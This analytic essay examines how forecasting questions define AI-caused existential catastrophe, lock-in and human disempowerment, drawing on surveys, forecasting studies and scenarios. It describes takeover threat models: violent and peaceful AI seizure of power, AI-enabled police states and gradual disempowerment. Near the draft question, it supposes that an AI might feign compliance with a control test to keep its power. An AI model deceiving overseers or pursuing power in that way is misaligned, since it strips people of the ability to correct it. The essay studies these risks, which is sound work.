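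Leaving out lock-in can also distort policy. Bostrom has argued that preventing civilisation-ending technologies might require extreme surveillance and policing, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. A government that counted only extinction would see almost no downside to the surveillance, because a police state could last for ever without making extinction more likely. If it also counted lock-in, it would have to weigh the reduced risk of extinction against the increased risk of a permanent police state.

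### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp object that definitions based on lost potential rely on contested values. They trace the standard definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: people should explore ways of becoming more than human, the best future contains the most total well-being, and effects on the far future matter most. They argue that few people hold all three. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

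Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 typology, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year, a classification most people would probably find absurd.

Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving open what humanity's "potential" is. He thinks humanity should first reach safety, then spend a long time reflecting on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can know whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, which may puzzle someone who values equality or virtue more than technology. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can easily see its values and reject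 them.

They also argue that the definitions are too vague for a replicable risk assessment, since none specifies how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. They propose studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. As a first step on that question, they suggest listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

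One reply is that a definition based on expected value doesn't favour any moral theory, because people can supply their own values. That's true, but the answer then depends on who is judging, as the dictatorship table shows. Ord's reply is that humanity can keep its options open and choose later. This works for an asteroid but works poorly for surveillance, where protecting one option may close off another.

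Greaves's answer is more useful for question writers. The general concept can stay value-laden, and researchers can use it to pick out particular events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, then analyse those events in more descriptive terms. This approach is close to Cremer and Kemp's list of dystopias, so the two sides may disagree more about terminology than about what to measure.

Extinction-only definitions aren't always neutral either. A forecaster may ask only about extinction to get a clear answer, but a regulator who makes extinction the only outcome that triggers a duty has decided that permanent tyranny does not matter enough to trigger one.

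### A boundary case: humans keep Earth, AIs take the rest

Suppose AIs take control without killing anyone and leave Earth to humans. People become healthier and richer and run their own affairs, but they can never settle other planets or influence what AIs do beyond Earth.

| Definition | Is it a catastrophe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | People are alive |
| Total extinction | No | People and AIs both exist |
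| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, on the usual reading | Humanity has permanently lost almost everything it could have reached |
| Greaves | Depends | Someone must judge how much value lay beyond Earth, and what the AIs do there |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Yes | Humanity has permanently lost its influence over the wider civilisation |

By Bostrom's standard, the size of the loss may depend on what the AIs do, because his wording refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include them. Humanity would have one planet, while one common estimate puts about four billion galaxies within reach of a civilisation starting from Earth. Perhaps little potential would be lost if the AIs filled those galaxies with flourishing beings, but nearly all of it would be lost if they filled them with paperclips, and the people on Earth might never find out which had happened.

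Many people compare this outcome with life today and conclude that things have improved. They see the lost galaxies as a missed opportunity that may never have been practical. Defenders of Bostrom's view reply that humanity is the only intelligent species known to be in a position to claim those galaxies, and has no good reason to give them up. Someone who thinks this outcome is very likely could consistently put the probability of "doom" at 20% and the probability of existential catastrophe above 90%.

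One participant in an online discussion of this problem suggested replacing the fraction with an absolute threshold. A future would count as very bad only if it contained less than 1,000 times the value of the happiest billion lives of 2024. If ten billion people lived that well on Earth in each 80-year lifetime, they would pass the threshold after about 8,000 years, so the boundary case would no longer count as a catastrophe.

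A small online poll showed people scenarios ranging from mass suffering to greater inequality in a richer world, and asked them to choose the mildest one they would still call "doom". About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and they were volunteers from a community that discusses AI risk a lot. The poll shows that people in this community use the word differently from one another, but it can't establish what the public thinks.

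Assuming that somebody builds AGI, the poll's author gave a 15% chance of catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life. That is a p(doom) of 15% or 75%, depending on whether the definition includes disempowerment.

### Researchers' answers to a joined question

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" rather than extinction alone, and randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. Everyone also received a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The figures below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and the later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues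 (2025).

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

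The answers don't fit together well. Respondents gave the outcome a higher mean probability when the stated cause was losing control of AI than when it was AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. The difference between the means is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The low mean for "extremely bad" effects is also strange. That category is at least as broad as extinction, and respondents had to assume that the advanced machines would exist, so the probability should if anything be higher. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have lowered the mean by reminding them of the good outcomes.

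The 100-year limit made little difference. Respondents either expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

No row in the survey results separates extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% may have meant 5% for extinction and almost nothing for disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" in the question adds to the ambiguity, because someone who thinks no form of survival could be as bad as extinction would count only extinction. The headlines left out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes them as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

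Scientific American also collected criticism from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required people to assume that machines that outperform humans would be built. The second complaint applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the questions about extinction or disempowerment. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, an AI company, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

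AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses some concerns about bias. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. But the response rate was only 15%, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts therefore looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found that their median was also 5%.

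This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence that 5% is a considered estimate, since people who have barely thought about a question may choose 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public also showed that such answers can depend heavily on a question's format and examples. The AI Impacts survey can show that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it can't establish how large it is.

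### The same words, other samples

Similar wording has produced very different numbers elsewhere.

| Sample | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, March 2026 | The researchers' wording, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% before the talk, 70% after |
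| Language models, November 2026 | The researchers' wording | 10% |

The safety leaders were 59 people attending a summit on existential risk who agreed to share their answers. Several complained about the word "disempowerment". One would not apply it to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

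A critic said that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared views and encouraged them to read memos promoting particular concerns. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% comes from a group that had already decided this problem was worth working on, so it can't represent expert opinion in general. The comments are more informative than the median because they show that even specialists answering the same question were estimating different events.

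The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which matched the answers of 89 people before and after a talk by Soares based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience for such a book is likely to be worried already, and the added assumption that companies proceed unimpeded probably raised the estimates further. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The study measures how one event affected its audience, some of whom may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

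Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered, in the same words. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model at about 7% at the cheap end and 13% at the expensive end. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best guess, though it raised the top of their plausible range.

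These 241 opinions are not independent. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the AI Impacts results, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk suggests that the models may be averaging what people have written, so they could convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. The higher figures from expensive models might reflect some knowledge of what AI can do, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and the study can't test that explanation.

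The models also gave loss of control over AI as the likely cause in 88% of their answers. But Kauk did not ask whether they expected people to be dead or merely powerless. Researchers could ask each model separately about extinction and about permanent disempowerment with people still alive, then compare the sum of those probabilities with its answer to the combined question. The whole study took 3,330 queries, so these questions would be easy to add. Researchers could also put them to human respondents, who would have to decide what they meant by disempowerment before estimating its probability.

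## Measuring lock-in and loss of human control

In 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to include dystopia in a forecasting question and gave up. They were running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project, whose 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

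Half of the participants were "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction this century below 1%. The other half were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in effective altruism recommended the concerned group. The participants read, argued and revised their forecasts over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the results can't show how common either view is.

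### What the study counted

The organisers wanted a definition close to Toby Ord's, which includes "unrecoverable dystopia". They interviewed experts and went through several rounds of discussion, but could not write satisfactory criteria for dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The final definition counted any of these events:

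- humanity goes extinct;
- the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

The million-year requirement defines "permanent" numerically. Nobody will ever check whether it is met, and it is stricter than it looks, because a population can stay below a million for that long only if something keeps stopping it from growing. If 10,000 people survived a disaster and their numbers grew by 0.1% a year, they would pass a million in about 4,600 years. At 0.001% a year, it would take about 460,000 years.

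The participants also made forecasts for less extreme outcomes. The medians were:

| Event caused by AI | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, as defined above | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of that wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

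The wider set consisted of extinction, a 50% fall in population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale of how people rate their lives. Rosenberg and colleagues present the 40% and 30% as a sign that the groups agree more about the long run. But both the outcomes and the time window changed between the first row and the last. Measured as a ratio, the gap narrowed mostly because the set of outcomes was widened. In percentage points, widening the set increased the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer window then reduced it to 10.

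The skeptics put most of the risk after 2100. They gave the wider set of outcomes a 12% chance of happening between 2100 and 2200 and a 20% chance between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group gave 3% and 1%. The skeptics' median probability that none of these outcomes would happen was 70%, which implies a 30% chance that at least one would. Their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median for the whole.

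The groups' order reversed on one outcome close to dystopia, with skeptics giving the higher estimate. The median skeptic gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 2%. With 11 people in each group, that difference means little by itself, but it suggests that "skeptic" describes someone's view of extinction better than their view of AI-enabled tyranny. Well-being is also a poor measure of tyranny, since people with no power might still rate their lives 7 out of 10.

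### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. Greenblatt expects a takeover to bring enormous economic growth, and expects whoever is in power to keep some people alive. Two of his counterexamples show how much the definition leaves out:

- AIs seize power by force and kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Many others survive, and the AIs leave them perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still plenty to live on.
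- AIs gain legal rights and compete peacefully in the economy. They respect most property rights, kill nobody, and end up with nearly all wealth and power.

In both cases the economy grows and the population stays above a million, so the answer would be "no". A question about mass death could identify the violent takeover but not the peaceful one, whatever the threshold. Greenblatt accepts that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful takeover is, since everyone alive might enjoy a full and comfortable life.

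If Greenblatt's fraction is right for a particular forecaster, a 10% forecast under the study's definition would correspond to 40% under Greenblatt's definition. The fraction can't be right for everybody, because the most worried participant's final forecast was 55%, and four times that is more than 100%.

Josh Rosenberg, one of the study's authors, replied that the definition seemed to capture a lot of the risk as the concerned participants saw it, but agreed that future studies need better questions about takeover. He was interested in Greenblatt's proposed test of whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. Greenblatt added the condition that the AIs not be successors whom people had chosen and would still endorse.

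That test has the advantage of measuring power before anyone abuses it. But a judge would have to estimate how well people could defend themselves in a war that hasn't happened. The ability to kill also doesn't distinguish a permanent loss of control from an ordinary, reversible danger, since several governments could already kill most of their own citizens.

### The displacement question

Some participants and early readers wanted to discuss takeover, so the organisers added a question on it. They asked in what year, if ever, participants would expect to agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens" and has at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "Never".

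Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics expected that AI would then take a long time to displace people, because some important tasks would still need them, robots would improve more slowly than software, and societies might choose not to deploy the technology widely.

A "yes" to the displacement question would also cover some outcomes that many people would welcome. People might follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or hand control to carefully chosen AI successors. They might also enhance themselves gradually until they became AIs. Some participants pointed out that displacement need not be bad, and Rosenberg called the question highly imperfect for this reason.

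The median member of the concerned group expected displacement by 2045 but gave existential catastrophe only a 20% chance by 2100. These participants must have expected many futures in which AI took over as the main force in the world without humanity dying out or collapsing. The displacement question groups these futures together, though they could be pleasant or like the one Greenblatt describes.

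The wording has other problems. Participants had to predict their own future opinion, so there is no independent judge to resolve the question, and none of the participants will be alive in 2450. The comparison with other species is also ambiguous, because in 2023 people decided how many cows there were but could not get rid of mosquitoes.

### Taking lock-in apart

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Governments usually change because leaders die, their successors want different things, or rivals overthrow them. An AI could keep an exact record of its goals, check every copy of itself against that record, and watch for rebellion.

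*What is lock-in*, by the group Formation Research, collects several definitions. Finnveden calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's definition requires a single decision-making AI with unchanging values at the top of the world order. Formation Research wants a measurable definition, so it calls a feature locked in if it stays constant between two distant dates, within error bounds that researchers choose for each study.

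By that definition, the Great Wall of China is locked in, and Formation Research uses it as an example. But the wall has lasted this long only because nobody has made enough effort to demolish it. A forecasting question about lock-in has to specify what is fixed, how widely, for how long, and whether anyone could reverse it.

It is hard to decide which features must stay fixed for a regime to count as locked in. A royal family may keep the throne for 300 years while everything else about the country changes, and a party may replace its leader every five years without changing a single policy. The definition also needs error bounds, which set how much the fixed features can vary. For example, they should settle whether a world government that keeps its surveillance but legalises private farming is still the same regime.

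Scope needs a threshold, as population does. William MacAskill's definition of lock-in includes cases that cover only part of the world, while Riedel uses "global lock-in" for one that covers all life originating on Earth. If a regime controls everyone except a million people on one island, those people might eventually start its overthrow, or they might have no influence at all.

Whether an outcome can be reversed depends on who would reverse it. Ord describes three kinds of dystopia. In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group imposes a world that others don't want. In an *undesired* one, hardly anybody wants the world they live in, but they can't coordinate to change it. In a *desired* one, people want their world because they are mistaken about how much better it could be.

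When defining lock-in, it works better to ask whether the people living under a regime could end it than whether anybody could. The second test would exclude many enforced dystopias, because the dictator could resign. In a desired dystopia, nobody is trying to rebel, so there are no failed rebellions to use as evidence. Forecasters therefore also have to ask what would happen if the people there wanted to end the regime.

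### Losing control gradually

People might lose control without any identifiable moment of takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. If AIs did all this work more cheaply, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to care what voters wanted, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

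Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like success, because GDP would grow quickly, crime might fall and elections would continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend, draft and explain laws. Economic criteria would then be misleading. The adversarial collaboration treated an economy below $1 trillion as a sign of catastrophe, but in this scenario the economy rises further above that threshold as people lose influence.

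In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud compared this with the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings also lost their power, though they kept their titles. Duvenaud thinks people might live in luxury for a long time before having to compete with machines for land or energy.

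Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, humanity gradually loses some of its power, then either fails to align its AI systems or suffers a much faster takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the process by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, how much AIs spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

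These numbers would be useful but ambiguous. If a company's AI makes 90% of its purchases under clear rules, its managers may have more control than managers elsewhere who personally sign everything an AI recommends. Laws that people can't understand are also not clear evidence of losing control to AI, since tax law was hard to understand long before ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful assistance from displacement, and where the tipping points lie, as unsolved problems. Until the tipping points are known, forecasters can predict the trend but can't tell when it would become a catastrophe.

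*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did half the important work, they might keep enough bargaining power to recover the rest. One could test that power by asking, for example, whether a general strike could still force a government to change its policy. That would be closer to a test of reversibility than AI's share of GDP.

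### When beliefs stop changing

A society's beliefs could also become locked in. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a loop in which a chatbot learns what its users believe, repeats it to them and then learns from their answers. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, though its answers partly reflect their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and grow more confident with each round.

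In the model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a number from noisy observations. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The group settles on a false value, and will never recover, if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, the group settles on a false belief once both weights exceed 0.1. Below that threshold, it eventually finds the truth. In simulations where the number of people multiplied by the two weights was 0.9, beliefs moved towards the correct value. When the product was 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a wrong value.

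The result depends on nobody noticing the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and new sources of information could change people's minds. They also ran simulations in which 100 language-model agents discussed four contested topics with an AI authority that had access to their opinions. The agents converged on an extreme view on every topic. But they never received new evidence against that view, so the simulations did not test whether the convergence was reversible. The researchers want to add such evidence in future work.

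Data from users are less clear. In roughly 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Diversity trends turned downward when new versions came out, which fits the hypothesis. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call the loss of diversity an early indicator of lock-in and a weaker condition than lock-in itself, which seems right because people can agree about something for decades and then change their minds.

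### Why no deadline can show permanence

A judge can confirm that a regime has lasted 50 years, but not that it will last forever. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it did last 50 years, it would look the same at that point as a regime that could never fall.

Long survival is only weak evidence of stability. If the yearly chance of collapse is a constant h, the chance of no collapse in T years is about e^(−hT), which drops to 5% when h is about 3/T. So 50 years without a collapse only gives reason to doubt yearly risks above about 6%. Ruling out a yearly risk of one in a million to the same standard would take about three million years without a collapse.

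Finnveden defines lock-in by how probable it is that something will last, so applying the definition doesn't require waiting to see whether it does. Lock-in can then be estimated, much as conservation biologists estimate the probability that an unseen species is extinct. New fieldwork can correct a biologist's estimate within a few years, but an estimate of permanence can only turn out wrong if the regime falls, so writers of forecasting questions have to use a substitute.

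**A fixed duration** is the simplest test. A question could count any loss of control that lasts 50 years. The Soviet Union, founded in December 1922, would have passed that test at the end of 1972, but it broke up 19 years later. A long duration also excludes takeovers that happen late in the forecasting window. If the deadline is 2100, a takeover in 2051 can't reach 50 years by then, so the question would resolve as "no" even if the takeover turned out to be permanent.

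**An expert judgement of reversibility** does not require that wait. A panel could estimate the chance that people would regain control within a century, and the question could resolve as "yes" if most members put that chance below some cut-off. The panel would have some evidence, such as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, which showed that people could still switch off those systems when a government insisted. That shutdown is only weak evidence about whether people could switch off systems that ran every hospital and army.

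But experts could badly misjudge a secretive regime. They might also disagree as widely as the skeptics and the concerned group, and then the answer would depend on who was on the panel. A regime that has locked itself in could also choose the panelists or intimidate them.

**Published indicators** can avoid that argument, as long as someone independent still publishes them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel used the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index for its question on democratic decline. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the index. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040, but gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more if AI progress is rapid.

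The institute describes the 25% as the chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies turn authoritarian. But the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten could also change because the list itself changed. If a democracy replaced Russia on the list, the number would fall without any country becoming freer.

The index also can't show whether a change is reversible. Manifold's *Will 40% of world's population or more live in authoritarian regimes* lists the index's figures for the share of people living under such regimes, which fell from 37.6% in 2014 to 32.7% in 2016, then rose to 39.4% in 2023. Countries can evidently move in both directions, so if four very large countries are authoritarian in 2040, the change might be permanent or might reverse after a decade or so.

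Whether democracy appears to be declining can depend as much on the choice of index as on events. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that democracy had stabilised after eight years of decline. Democracy Without Borders notes that, for the same period, Freedom House reported a twentieth consecutive year of decline in freedom, and V-Dem, a research project at a Swedish university, put democracy back at about its 1978 level. A lack of data does not explain the disagreement, since V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and covers over 600 attributes of democracy.

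An index may also disappear or change its methods before the deadline. In Manifold's *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, if the EIU's index ends or changes significantly, the question's author will pick the next best alternative after talking to the participants. This rule is sensible, but the 2025 results show that the alternative could give a different answer.

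The biggest gap for AI is that these indices measure how people govern people. A country with fair elections, a free press and high turnout would score well even if its ministers only passed on what AI advisers had decided. An index might detect an AI-enabled dictatorship but largely miss gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring how much an AI undoes

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) measures the size of a loss instead of how long it lasts. It compares the outcome of deploying an AI with two reference points. *Baseline value* is what the AI's designer could expect if nobody deployed it. *Orthogonal value* is what the designer could expect from events unrelated to anything the designer wants, as if all the benefits of past human effort had gone.

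Write V∅ for baseline value and V⊥ for orthogonal value. An AI's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so its η is tiny. An AI that undid everything people had built would have an η of 1. A malicious AI could do even worse than orthogonal value, but Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with AIs that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing other goals.

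In their small example, each square on a 48 × 48 board represents a state of the world. One square is the best possible state, another is the worst, and the squares around each are nearly as good or as bad. People have already moved the world close to the best square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 is the value of staying put and 3.7 comes from further progress. A position chosen without regard to what people want is as likely to be near the worst square as the best, so the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that achieves 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5.

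If the AI freezes the world exactly as it is today, it achieves 4.1 and is catastrophic to degree 0.47, even though nothing has become worse. The definition is useful for thinking about lock-in because it can count lost progress as well as lost lives and wealth.

However, it can't replace a test of permanence. In the example, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the steps after the first 50 together carry about 0.5% of the total weight. An AI could serve people well for 50 steps, then ruin the world permanently, and still score close to the baseline. Discounting later steps less steeply would reduce this problem.

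The definition also uses the designer's preferences as its standard. If the designer is a would-be dictator, an AI that makes the dictatorship permanent performs very well by this standard. Outside a toy example, nobody can calculate the two reference values with any precision. For the computer game Minecraft, Marklund and colleagues have to argue informally that a randomly filled world would lose everything a player had built.

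### A draft question on three scenarios

The following question is an illustration, and its numbers are only examples. It would resolve as "yes" if all of these were true on 31 December 2060:

1. AI systems, or a ruling group that depends on AI systems to stay in power, have final control over the armed forces and the making of laws.
2. They have this control in countries that contain at least 80% of the world's people.
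3. They have had it for at least ten years without a break.
4. At least ten members of a 15-person panel think there is less than a 5% chance that the people living there could end it within 50 years, if most of them wanted to.

If fewer than ten panel members can answer freely, the question is void. How it would work depends on the scenario:

- **Police state.** In 2045 a group of rulers uses AI surveillance and robot soldiers to seize every major country. Eight billion people are still alive in 2060, and no protest lasts more than a day.
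- **Recallable government.** In 2045 voters in most countries hand their governments over to AIs, but keep the right to take power back by referendum. They have since done so twice, over schools and policing, and the AIs complied.
- **Rubber stamp.** Elections continue everywhere. Since 2045, ministers have approved whatever their AI advisers draft, and the world economy has grown tenfold.

| Scenario | Existential catastrophe in the 2023 study | Displacement question | Draft question |
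|---|---|---|---|
| Police state | No | Probably no, because people still rule | Yes, if the panel can answer |
| Recallable government | No | Probably yes | No |
| Rubber stamp | No | Probably yes | Unclear |

The draft works best on the case of the recallable government. In this case, AIs run most of the world, but the panel has seen people take power back and would probably expect that they could do so again.

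The rule about void questions works badly for the police state. Its rulers have good reason to silence the panel, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted the takeover would then get no credit. Resolving the question as "yes" whenever the panel can't answer would create the opposite problem, because a nuclear war that killed the panel would count as lock-in. The date of the takeover also affects the answer, which would be "no" if the rulers had taken over in 2051 instead of 2045, even though daily life in 2060 might be the same.

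The hardest case to judge is a government that rubber-stamps the advice of its AIs. Ministers still have final control by law, so a resolver who read the question literally would answer that humans had not lost control. The resolver could look for cases where ministers overruled their AI advisers, but finding none would prove little, because ministers who receive excellent advice may have no reason to reject it. A deliberate test would be more informative. Every few years, a parliament could choose a policy that the AI advisers opposed, order the government to carry it out, and check whether it did. The policy would have to matter enough to give the AIs a reason to resist, so the test could be expensive. An AI that expected the test might also comply in order to keep its power.

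## Deciding whether AI caused the catastrophe

A death toll shows how bad a disaster was, but not whether AI caused it. Large disasters usually have several causes, and AI could easily be one of them without being the main one. Here are three invented cases that a resolver might have to judge:

1. Aided pandemic: six people want to start a pandemic but lack the skill. An AI model helps them design a virus, they release it, and 900 million people die.
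2. False alarm: an AI warning system reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening. The president has eight minutes to decide, believes the report and launches. The war and the famine that follows kill a billion people.
3. Dosing error: hospitals around the world let one AI system set drug doses. A flaw in it kills about 3,000 patients a day, which is under 2% of the world's normal deaths, and nobody notices for five years. By then about 5.5 million people have died.

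The first two would pass the usual threshold of 10% of humanity. The third would fall far short of it but would pass the lower thresholds in many questions about AI accidents.

### From main cause to contributing cause

In the Ragnarök series on Metaculus, Tamay asks whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. To count, the catastrophe must be "principally due to" the deployment of AI systems, so whoever resolves the question has to rank the causes. That is easy for the dosing error but much harder for the pandemic. The pandemic deaths required both the attackers' intention and the skill they got from the model, so there is no meaningful way to say which contributed more.

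Another approach is to ask who is at fault. Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) contains about 30 forecasting questions, including one, reproduced in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, on how much harm an AI system will do within three days. AI must be the "primary cause" of the harm, and Carlini suggests judging this by who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that nobody reviews, and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. They don't count if an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes reviews the design and signs off on it, because the engineer is then at fault.

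Assigning blame is easier than ranking causes because courts and the public do it all the time. But the legal half can't apply literally, since courts hold people and companies liable, not software. Also, under the rule about signing off, an engineer who approves 400 designs a day without reading them takes the blame for all 400, so companies could lower the count of AI catastrophes without preventing any by hiring people to sign things. The president in the false alarm would take the blame in much the same way, unless advisers had promised that the warning system never made mistakes.

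Other questions compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an incident only if it would not have happened without the AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required AI to be the direct or proximate cause. This included events that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" substantial AI involvement in the year before.

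These two tests are worded similarly but give opposite answers on the pandemic. The Manifold market's creator later clarified that an AI used only as a research assistant doesn't count, but that it would if the attackers had told it to cause a disaster and let it do the planning. The tournament's definition has no such exception, but it has the one-year limit. If the model finished its work in March and the attackers kept the virus in a freezer until June of the following year, AI would no longer count as the cause under that definition.

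Judges can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they would have to estimate it. Suppose amateur groups like this one succeed 40% of the time with the model and 5% of the time without it, and the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. Then 35 of every 40 successful attacks, or 87.5%, would have failed without the model. If the attackers were experts who would succeed 30% of the time on their own and still 40% with the model, that share drops to 25%, so most of their successful attacks would have worked anyway.

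A but-for test also fails when there is a backup cause. If a second group, working without AI, released an equally deadly virus in the same week, the deaths would have happened with only one of the viruses, so by this test neither caused them.

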